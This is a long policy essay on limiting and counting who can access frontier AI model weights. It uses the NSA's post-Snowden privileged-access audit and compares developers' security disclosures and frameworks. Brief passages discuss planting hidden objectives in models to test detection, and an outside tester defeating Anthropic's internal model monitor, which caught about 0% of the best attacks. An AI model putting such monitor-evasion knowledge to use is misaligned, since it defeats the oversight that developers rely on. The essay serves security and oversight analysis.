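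People who want the number in the low tens would also want to know whether the interface prevents the weights from being extracted. Researchers being happy with it wouldn't show that. The evidence would have to come from a skilled red team, hired to attack the system, that starts with a researcher's permissions and fails to get the weights out. Repeated failures would also be a reason to let more researchers use the interface.

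Safety research still lacks a comparison between access to activations and access to weights. Researchers could plant hidden objectives or secret loyalties in models, then give different teams an API, activations or the full weights, with the same training data and time. If the teams with the weights found many more of the planted flaws, a limit that shut out safety researchers would be hard to defend.

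The risk from concentrated power is harder to test, because a drill can't show how people would act with that much at stake. A company could still have an executive ask staff for an improper copy of the weights, without telling them it's a drill, and see whether anyone refuses or reports it. No AI developer appears to have published the results of such a drill.

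## Why the number grows, and ways to hold it down

A developer that accepts the drawbacks of giving only a small group access to its weights still has to keep the group small. Hardly any company plans to give hundreds of people access, but the number grows because each request looks reasonable by itself and companies add people faster than they remove them.

### How access spreads

A young AI company may have a single team that trains a model, tests it and puts it online. As the company grows, it divides this work among several groups. One handles pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Another handles post-training, which turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. Others evaluate what the model can do, test its safeguards or study its internals. Each group that receives the model from another has some reason to access its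 weights, so dividing the work gives more people access even if the amount of work stays the same.

More teams also produce more files. A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every six hours leaves 360 checkpoints. A post-training team that tries ten variations on a finished model creates ten more sets of weights, and may keep them in its own storage, where all its members can read them. New members often get access when the company adds them to the team's group account, without anyone deciding to grant it.

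Supporting new kinds of chips adds engineers to the number of people with access. Anthropic's disclosed computing commitments include Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and SpaceX's Nvidia-based Colossus data centers, according to the investment site InterCapital. Each type of chip needs its own low-level code, and when the model gives worse answers on one chip than on another, someone has to find out why. New clouds also add people, because each has its own storage and administrators. In February 2026, OpenAI added a partnership with Amazon and new Nvidia computing power for running its models, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

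Round-the-clock support multiplies these numbers. A company that keeps two people on duty at all hours for each of three types of chip needs at least 26 engineers, already more than the 20 people RAND would allow to copy weights. One shared rota would need only nine, but each of them would have to understand all three systems. The company could avoid giving these engineers access to the weights by building tools that let them restart and diagnose a service without opening the files. Without such tools, it will probably give them all access in case they need it while on duty.

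Outside assessors also add to the number if they can read the weights. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four groups that will examine its models and safeguards, partly in a secure environment at OpenAI. One of them, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability, the field most likely to need the weights.

### Staff numbers at two developers

The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 by late that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic then grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people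 and cited in Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | no figure |
| March 2026 | no figure | 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | no figure |
| End of 2026 (planned) | no figure | 8,000 |

Many of the new employees sell the product or review contracts and don't need the weight files, so company size is a poor measure of how many people have access. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of all staff, according to an account of the study on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩*, 2026). If those shares roughly fit the end of 2024 and September 2026, technical staff still grew from about 570 to almost 3,000. Most requests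 for access would come from these staff, but the figures don't show how many people made one.

The difference matters when a company reports access as a percentage. Suppose 250 of a company's 940 employees, or 27%, could read the weights. If the company grew to 5,300 employees and the same 250 kept their access, it could report that the share had fallen below 5% even though no one had lost access.

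### Grants and how long they last

A simple relation connects the number of people who have access with the decisions that put them there:

people with access = new grants per month × average months each grant lasts

If a company makes ten grants of access a month and each lasts 24 months, 240 people have access at a time. If each grant lasts two months, 20 people do. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory, by which the average number of people with access equals the number of grants per month multiplied by their average length in months. The calculation assumes that the rates are fairly steady, that each grant goes to a different person, and that an extension counts as part of the original grant.

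The number of people with access can grow even if the policy never changes. A company that starts from nothing and makes ten 24-month grants a month has 120 people with access after one year and 240 after two. If the grants instead lasted until people left the company, an average of four years later, the number would eventually reach 480.

Hiring increases the number of people with access further. Anthropic's staff grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months. If a company's access requests grew in proportion, from ten a month to 56, and then levelled off, 1,344 people would eventually have access under 24-month grants. To hold the number at 240 without refusing anyone, the company would have to shorten the average grant to a little over four months.

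Refusing requests also lowers the number, but it takes many refusals. If grants last 24 months and ten requests arrive each month, a company that wants only 20 people to have access can approve ten requests a year and must refuse the other 110. Each refusal may delay someone's work. Expiry can matter more than a strict approver, mainly because ending a grant when the work is finished delays nobody.

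| Policy (ten requests a month) | With access at any one time | With access at some point in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all, 24 months each | 240 | 360 |
| Approve half, 24 months each | 120 | 180 |
| Approve all, two months each | 20 | 140 |
| Approve half, two months each | 10 | 70 |

The right-hand column adds a year's new grants to the people who had access when the year began. Shortening grants from 24 months to two cuts the number of people with access at any one time by 92%, but the yearly number by only 61%. Shorter grants therefore do more against stolen passwords than against dishonest employees. Even so, a company that kept 24-month grants would have to refuse about six requests in ten to bring the yearly number down to 140, as two-month grants do.

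An outsider who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third. At Quillon, the imaginary developer, 96 people use a temporary grant in a year and 11 hold one on the day of the count. If each person has one grant and 11 people also held one when the year began, the other 85 grants started during the year. Quillon therefore issues about seven grants a month, and they last almost seven weeks on average. A company that reported the same figures but claimed its grants last a day would need to explain the discrepancy.

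### Fewer requests and shorter grants

A restricted interface holds the number down because fewer people need to request direct access to the weights. If it meets eight of every ten requests, a company that made ten grants a month now makes two, and with 24-month grants the number of people with access should fall from 240 to 48. This takes two years if the company leaves the old grants alone, because only ten of them expire each month while two new ones begin. Revoking the old grants when the interface opens would be quicker, and people could reapply if they find they can't manage without direct access.

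The interface will also miss some tasks, and even small gaps affect many people. Suppose it covers 90% of all kinds of task, and each researcher does 12 different kinds in a year. If the gaps fall at random, the interface will cover everything for only 0.9^12, or 28%, of researchers. The other 72% will have a reason to request direct access at some point. New research methods create new gaps, and the engineers who maintain the interface may need access themselves. An interface therefore works much better if each grant of direct access lasts only a short time.

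Expiring grants fail mainly because approvers keep renewing them. If approvers extend a two-month grant half the time it runs out, the average grant lasts four months and 40 people have access. If they extend it nine times out of ten, the average grant lasts 20 months and 200 people have access, almost as many as under the old policy. The company can still truthfully say that all its grants expire after two months. Requiring a new reason for each extension helps if someone reads it.

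A few permanent exceptions can also undo most of the gain. If nine of the ten people granted access each month keep it for two months and the tenth keeps it for four years, the short grants eventually account for 18 people at any time and the long ones for 48. The total is 66, more than three times the intended 20. Permanent exceptions often begin with a program, such as a training job that would crash if its permissions expired. Engineers give the program a permanent account, and everyone who can control the program keeps access to the weights through it. Periodic reviews, in which managers confirm who still needs access, can catch some of these exceptions, but a manager with a long list may approve everyone on it.

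### Fixed places, second approvers and central storage

A company can also limit the number of people with access in advance. It might create 50 places with direct access and let the head of research fill 30 and the head of infrastructure fill 20. Once those places are full, each head would have to remove someone before adding anyone. They would then have to decide whether the newcomer needs access more than the person who has it now, which makes it harder to approve requests automatically. The company can also ask the head responsible for a place why an engineer who has changed jobs still has it.

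The number of places and the length of a grant determine how many requests a company can meet. Fifty places with two-month grants allow 25 new grants a month, but with 24-month grants they allow only about two. If ten people a month ask for six months each, 50 places allow only 8.3 grants a month. If every place is taken and nobody is waiting at the start, 20 people will be waiting after a year, and the next to ask will wait almost two and a half months. Managers then have good reason to hoard places, let people use a colleague's login or argue for raising the limit to 75. A fixed limit is useful because it makes this pressure visible, but it needs to be combined with short grants or a good interface. It also needs a few spare places for emergencies, or the company will have to exceed the limit in the first serious outage.

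Multi-party authorization depends on the approver's attention. Suppose 240 engineers each need the weights for one day a month. One-day grants would cut the number with access on a typical working day from 240 to 12, but somebody would have to judge 12 requests every working day. That would take two hours at ten minutes per request, and an approver who spent only ten seconds on each would probably protect nothing.

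AI agents are likely to make human attention scarcer. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. If agents also start to send access requests, a company could easily let another agent approve the routine ones in place of a second person.

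Central storage reduces the number of places from which anyone could copy the weights. If five sites store the weights and each has eight storage administrators, 40 people may have access through their jobs, even if they aren't on the official list of readers. With two sites, that number falls to 16. Readers are also much easier to count when there are only two sets of permissions to examine.

But people have good reasons to make local copies. Reading a 1.4-terabyte model over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second takes about 19 minutes. A researcher who loads it five times a day would spend more than an hour and a half waiting, and will be tempted to keep a copy nearby. A company that wants researchers to keep using central storage has to make it fast, or let them run their code next to it. Some copies are unavoidable, since every data center that serves the model needs one. Backups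 and old experiments are easier to cut down. If the company kept one checkpoint a week from that 90-day run, it would have 13 to protect instead of 360. One bad permission in central storage exposes everything there, so the few remaining administrators need closer supervision than the 40 did.

For a developer that already has hundreds of people on its list, setting access to expire is probably the best place to start, because it doesn't have to wait for a better interface. Once that interface exists, fewer people can show that they still need the files, which keeps renewals from becoming automatic. All of this depends on knowing who has access, which a much older organization than any AI company found surprisingly difficult.

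### The NSA's attempt to cut its administrators

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, a job that gives people unusually broad access to computer systems so they can maintain them.

In August 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a cybersecurity conference that the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators (The World, 2013). He expected automation to take over their work. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013) reported him saying that people had been transferring data and securing networks when machines were probably better at it, and that the agency was making the change "not fast enough".

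Congress later ordered an audit of the NSA's reforms. The resulting report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), stayed classified until the New York Times sued for it. The newspaper published a censored version in June 2017 (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*).

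After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 measures under the name Secure the Net. In June 2015, it told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors examined seven of the measures, which they considered especially important for controlling insiders, and visited four sites.

| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administrator roles | Implemented |
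| Count the system administrators and remove unneeded privileges | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly implemented |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effectively implemented |

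Privileged users, such as system administrators, have more access to a system than ordinary work on it requires. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency took steps to identify these users but not to reduce their number. Before the reform, the agency didn't know how many it had. In June 2013 it gave the Director of National Intelligence's office a figure, which officials said came from a spreadsheet kept by hand. When the auditors asked to see the spreadsheet, the officials no longer had it. Despite repeated requests, they also couldn't document how many privileged users there were before or after the purge, or how many the agency had removed.

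The purge was rather crude. According to the agency's deputy chief information officer, the NSA "arbitrarily" took privileged access away from a number of users and told them to reapply by email, with a justification, between July and September 2013. It left the remaining privileged users alone. The agency recorded the reduction as complete in July, when people had only begun to reapply. The auditors' timeline, which runs to May 2016, shows the number of privileged users rising steadily from the start of re-enrolment. The auditors thought the agency should have used the number of re-enrolled users as the starting point for a reduction, rather than reporting it as the reduction.

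Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people whom the NSA allows to move data on and off its systems with removable media. They are the closest equivalent to the 20 people whom RAND would let copy model weights. The NSA had kept the agents' names on a manual list too, which became corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014, it made everyone who wanted this permission apply from scratch. It declared a reduction by comparing the number of requests with its old estimate, which it admitted it couldn't substantiate. The number of approved agents then rose throughout the following year. Although the measure's title was about reducing the number of agents, the deputy chief information officer said its aim had only ever been to overhaul how the agency approved people.

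The physical two-person rule also had gaps. At three of the four sites, the auditors found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms.

Motherboard thought it likely that the NSA had been hiding how widespread this access was. The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy and didn't accuse the agency of hiding anything. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks. The agency asked them to rephrase this to reflect the urgency at the time. It accepted their recommendations but called its overall progress "a good news story", pointing out that it had several layers of defence and that its work changed daily with world events.

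It is unclear whether Alexander's 90% cut took place. The audit covers all privileged users, not just administrators, and the published version redacts the counts. The agency did review its administrators and remove privileges from some who didn't need them, so the number of administrators may have fallen even as the wider group grew. Because the first spreadsheet is missing, nobody can tell whether the NSA had more privileged users in 2016 than before the leak. The audit does show that the number of privileged users rose after the purge and that the agency had reported success without evidence.

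### How far the case applies to AI developers

The NSA had advantages that an AI developer lacks. Its staff held security clearances, its director had publicly promised the cut, and Congress was watching. It had also just suffered the kind of theft the cut was meant to prevent. If those conditions didn't produce a documented reduction, a company's announcement that it has sharply limited access deserves some scepticism until somebody checks it.

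The same pattern of growth applies to any access list, because the list's size depends on how many grants an organization makes each month and how long they last. A purge removes people once but changes neither of these. If a developer with 240 people on its list removed them all and kept making ten 24-month grants a month, the list would be back at 240 within two years. If 70% of the old holders regained access in the first three months, the list would have 198 people by then, 168 returning and 30 new.

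AI developers can count the people with access much more easily than the NSA could, though. The NSA ran a vast collection of systems, some of them at sites it didn't control, and a contractor in Hawaii had taken about 1.5 million documents from them. A developer has to protect a limited set of very large files, mostly on modern systems that can record permissions automatically. It can also give most researchers an interface that doesn't expose the files, whereas it is harder to keep someone who administers a whole computer system away from its contents. So the NSA case is poor evidence that a developer couldn't cut its list to 50 people, though it is better evidence that a developer could mistakenly believe it had.

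The NSA's worst mistake was that it could supply neither the number of people who had access before its cut nor the number it removed, so auditors had to reconstruct what they could from old emails. Developers can avoid this fairly easily by checking each month that the number of people with access at the start, plus those added, minus those removed, equals the number at the end. A company that begins with 240, adds ten and removes 25 should finish with 225. If its systems show 260, 35 people have gained access in a way the company isn't recording. For the check to work, the company has to use the same definition of access every month and make its first count before it starts removing people.

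## What developers have said and what rules require

A monthly count helps outsiders only if the developer publishes it or lets someone else inspect it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their controls on access to weights in some detail, but neither gives a headcount there. A control such as approval by a second employee works the same way whether 20 people can ask for access or 2,000. Other developers have named a group instead, but a phrase like "core research team" could mean 15 people or 400. To compare a developer with RAND's limits, outsiders need a number and an explanation of what it counts.

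### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covered two-party authorization and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's first Risk Report (February 2026) listed ten notable controls on its weights. Under these controls, a second employee has to approve requests for access. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and technical controls stop anyone from writing the weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

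None of the ten controls limits how many people can have access. The hourly login only checks identity and does not limit how long permission lasts, so an engineer can keep the same permission for years.

Anthropic removed some text about the approval rule from the public version, citing public safety in February. In April, it repeated the list in a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview and marked a redaction in the same place, but cited intellectual property. By August, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Outsiders therefore know that the company has a two-person rule, but not whether the rule has exceptions.

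The February report confirms that the policy Anthropic rewrote that month still excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it promises to protect against. Anthropic still defines these insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and says that defending against them would take more security investment than it has achieved so far. The promise therefore doesn't cover threats from many of the people a headcount would include, which makes the size of that group more important. The definition also allows for persistent access, so the two-person rule isn't evidence that Anthropic has abolished standing permissions.

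In August, Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop such insiders and the most capable states, ai.rud.is reported. It expected the problem to get harder because new computing power comes from providers whose security varies, and because models are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes easier ways to exploit its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly.

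Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help design novel biological weapons or automate AI research. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes the SL3 limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, so the policy may indirectly recommend those limits. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a commitment, and "roughly in line" may refer to the attackers a company can stop rather than to RAND's list of measures.

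The recommendation could become relevant soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The security goals it set out in October 2026 extend past that date. It aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. If the records include every use of the weights, Anthropic should be able to count the people who have used them, but it would still have to trace permissions to find everyone who could use them.

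Anthropic has also been testing how people could work under much tighter security. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to move systems that serve its models into isolated environments in the near future. Its October update gave no figure for the lost productivity, which would help settle whether limiting access to a small group is workable, since RAND wants anyone with direct access at SL3 to work in an isolated environment.

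### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that building models leaves "many people with access to the model weights". This is unusually candid, but "many" is too vague to compare with other figures.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out levels of security measures for model weights. The lowest level consisted of ordinary industry controls such as multi-factor authentication and basic access control. Higher levels included steps towards removing unilateral access.

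Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses RAND's security levels instead. The company recommends a level for each dangerous capability:

| What the model can do | Recommended security | What this may involve for access |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | Level 2+ | Background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and a dedicated insider-risk team |
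| Substantially accelerate AI development | Level 3 | Measures "to prevent unilateral access" |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Level 4 | Further isolation of the weights |

Google DeepMind's Level 3 does not include RAND's numerical limits, which begin at SL3. In a footnote, Google DeepMind explains that it follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks, which contain the numbers. The company could therefore give 500 people access to a model at Level 3 without departing from its framework.

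Google DeepMind says Level 3 security "may include" measures against unilateral access, but does not require them. It can also accept a lower level than it recommends if it judges its security adequate, for instance because other models with similar capabilities have no better protection. It recommends Level 4 on the understanding that the whole field adopts it.

Google DeepMind justifies these choices by arguing that society could adapt to the theft of a model capable of cyberattacks, partly through automated defence, and that stronger security would slow innovation. It also believes that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with insider misuse of such models. This statement is more confident than Anthropic's admission, which concerns insiders who steal the weights rather than insiders who misuse the model.

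Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version of the framework as an improvement, particularly because Level 2+ is stricter, but concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

### OpenAI, Meta and other developers

OpenAI and Meta made more specific public statements in 2023, which are now mainly of historical interest. Before an AI safety summit that autumn, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", as VentureBeat reported. This restricted the weights to two organizations but set no limit on how many people within them could have access, and Microsoft has far more employees than OpenAI. The statement is probably out of date, because OpenAI has since made an agreement with Amazon for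 running its models.

Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" it. This is the principle of least privilege, so everyone whose job requires the weights can have access, however many people that is.

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares with nine others, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. One element is model weight security, which METR defines as measures to prevent access "by unauthorized actors". A limit on headcount instead reduces the number of authorized people, which could be a thousand even at a company with excellent defences against unauthorized access.

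METR's list includes no Chinese developer. For a company like Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its models, a limit on access could matter only before release.

| Developer | What it said | What it reveals about the number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | A second employee approves access to weights | A control that works with a group of any size |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The industry should reach roughly RAND SL4 for some future models | An indirect reference to RAND's limits, without a commitment |
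| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Many people" have access | A large group, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Level 3 may include measures against unilateral access | A possible control that works with a group of any size |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Only OpenAI and Microsoft hold the weights | Two organizations, with no figure for people |
| Meta, 2023 | Only staff whose job requires it have access | As many people as there are such jobs |

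### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have reviewed parts of Anthropic's safety work, but the published accounts of those reviews don't describe anyone checking how many people can access the weights. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research, but the report lists the weight controls in an appendix on security.

The August report had even less outside scrutiny. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not done so. Anthropic does plan to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once its models can automate AI research.

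Anthropic has already let an outsider test something at least as sensitive as an access list. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors how the company's own staff and agents use its models. Anthropic published the results, including the finding that the monitor caught about 0% of attacks that used the best strategy a human had devised, but kept the strategy secret. An outsider could examine access to the weights in the same way, by tracing permissions inside the company and publishing the number of people with access but not their names.

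Security certificates offer some assurance about how a company manages access, but not about how many people have it. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used standards. An auditor under such a standard can check that managers review the access list and that departing employees lose their permissions, but a company with 400 properly approved and regularly reviewed people on its list could still pass.

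Google DeepMind writes that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for ways in. These tests can show that an outsider could reach the weights, but they don't measure how many employees can.

### What graders of safety frameworks found

For the AI risk group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported the scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

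| Dimension | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The risk treatment dimension covers protection of the weights, which it calls "containment measures," along with safeguards for deployed models and evidence that a model is safe. The 21% therefore does not measure limits on access alone. A company could score well on risk treatment because of strong safeguards against misuse, even if it let all its researchers copy the weights.

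The scores also measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect actual practice. They also acknowledge that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company that limited access to 30 carefully supervised people would get no credit for doing so if its framework didn't mention it. The scores predate the frameworks Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026.

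The criteria are more useful here than the totals. Stelling and colleagues want a company to define measurable indicators of risk and of control, and to set in advance how strong the controls must be at each level of risk. The number of people with access would make a good control indicator. For example, a developer could promise that once a model can automate AI research, no more than 50 people will have direct read access to it. Anyone with the right records could check that promise, unlike a statement that Level 3 "may include" measures against unilateral access.

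According to Stelling and colleagues, the frameworks often use wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points that matter most. They accept that technical uncertainty may justify some of this flexibility, but the wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has met its commitments. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Google DeepMind's provision for matching the security of similar models carries the same danger, because if every developer gives 300 people access, each can cite the others to justify that number.

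Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. This matters particularly for access lists, because an internal auditor could compare the official list with the permissions in the company's systems without revealing anything to outsiders.

### What laws and codes ask for

California and the European Union both rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

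This arrangement gives companies a reason to avoid stating numbers. If a developer commits to giving no more than 50 people direct access, adding a 51st is plainly a violation, whereas if it commits only to restricting access "as appropriate", the state would have to argue about what was appropriate. A legislature could correct this by requiring every developer to state a figure of its own choosing. Anthropic keeps the framework it wrote for SB 53 separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so a number in the voluntary policy might not carry the same legal risk.

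The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework meeting specified criteria. The office can therefore receive details that a company would not want to publish.

METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security. For unreleased weights, the sample includes encryption and limits on unmonitored internal access. METR warns that the sample may not fully adhere to the Code, so it is only an indirect guide to the Code's requirements. Because the limits apply to unmonitored access, a company could respond by removing people from its access list or by keeping everyone on it and recording what they do.

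President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the federal government documentation about "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of certain powerful models, and about how they protected those weights, VentureBeat reported. "Possession" might have covered a cloud provider that stored a copy, but probably not every engineer who could open one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

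Lawmakers can also write rules about thefts of weights rather than access to them. In a proposal for US legislation, Anthropic (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include the unauthorized exfiltration or malicious modification of a model's weights. Under an incident rule like this, the government would learn about thefts that the company has noticed. The rule would treat a developer that gives 20 people access the same as one that gives 2,000 people access until an incident occurred at one of them.

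### The case for publishing the number

If developers published the number of people with access, outsiders could compare them with each other and with RAND's limits, and see whether the group was growing. A published number would also have shortened the argument over Anthropic's insider definition. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka had to guess how many people the definition covered, which Anthropic could have stated in one sentence.

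Publishing the number of people with access would also put pressure on companies. A manager who will have to explain next year why the number rose from 80 to 240 has a reason to let old grants expire. The NSA's leaders reported a reduction that auditors could not confirm. A company would find that harder to do if it had to publish its totals every year, using a method that outsiders could inspect.

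Anthropic has already shown that a developer can publish the number of people who had access they shouldn't have had, even when that number is embarrassing. In August it disclosed that roughly 50,000 people working for data vendors had used its models for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biology, according to ai.rud.is. Those people could only query the models, and Anthropic disclosed this after it had fixed the problem.

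### The case against

The obvious objection to publishing the figure is that it would help a thief. Anthropic says it redacts parts of its roadmap to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, likewise declined to discuss particular cloud partners with Habryka, who accepted that it can be tricky to give outsiders information they can verify without also helping attackers.

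How much a published count, without names, would help a foreign intelligence service depends on how large the count is. At Quillon, the imaginary developer with 1,400 employees, 188 people can reach a usable copy of the model without a colleague's approval. A service that recruited Quillon employees at random would need about seven recruits, on average, to find one of them. If only 20 people had such access, it would need about 67. The service would therefore learn from a large count that it could recruit almost anyone, and from a small one that it should find out the names first. A company with a large count has more to fear from publishing it, but also more reason to reduce it beforehand.

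A list of names, teams or locations would be far more useful to an intelligence service recruiting insiders than the total number of people with access, and nobody needs those details to compare companies. A competent service could probably also make a rough estimate of the total from job advertisements and employees' online profiles.

Redaction also hides little from a state that already has a source inside the company. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, and it had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Anyone who recruited one of them could learn what the public version leaves out. Redaction probably works better against criminals without a source in the company, and it certainly works against journalists and customers.

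Secrecy has some value as one layer of defence. Anthropic says that the system that monitors its models relies to a significant extent on "security by obscurity". The argument for secrecy is strongest for details an attacker can act on directly, such as which kinds of activity the monitor misses. It is weaker for the number of people with access, because a thief who learns that the number is 140 still doesn't know how to get access.

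The objection that a company can manipulate the figure without lying is harder to answer. If Quillon reported its 188 people while a rival with the same arrangements reported only the 24 names on its access list, the more honest company would look almost eight times as exposed. A rule that required a number without defining it would reward the company that chose the narrowest definition.

A company could also lower the published number without improving its security, leaving just as many routes to the weights. It could take the count just after a batch of temporary access grants had expired, or move engineers to a contractor and count only employees. It could give an AI agent permission to read the weights and leave the people who direct the agent out of the count.

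### Ways to disclose it

A common definition would remove much of this freedom. Developers could report separate totals for the groups that RAND distinguishes: people who can run code under an output cap, people who can read the weights directly, and people who can make copies. They could also report how many people have unilateral access of any kind and how many had it at any point in the year, so that choosing a favorable day to count would make less difference. The totals should include contractors, cloud staff and anyone who can direct an agent with access.

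Publishing a range would reveal less than publishing an exact number. A developer might report, six months after the count, that between 50 and 100 people had direct access. But a range can hide growth. If the number of people with access rose from 55 to 95, an increase of 73%, the developer would report the same range both times.

A developer could instead give the exact figures to someone bound to secrecy. Anthropic did this with other sensitive material in its February 2026 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The company made the redacted text available to its technical employees, planned to show it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. For an access count, a reviewer could publish a short statement that the total was below 100, that it followed the agreed definition, and that nothing important was missing.

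Outside evaluators who work inside the companies would be well placed to do this. OpenAI announced its first group in November 2026. Anthropic has also committed to embedding evaluators, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support their access and protect their independence. The evaluators would need to see permissions across the company's systems, but wouldn't need access to the weights themselves.

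Confidential reporting works only if the recipient asks for evidence. If a regulator accepts a developer's total without seeing how the company produced it, the number could be as hard to verify as the NSA's.
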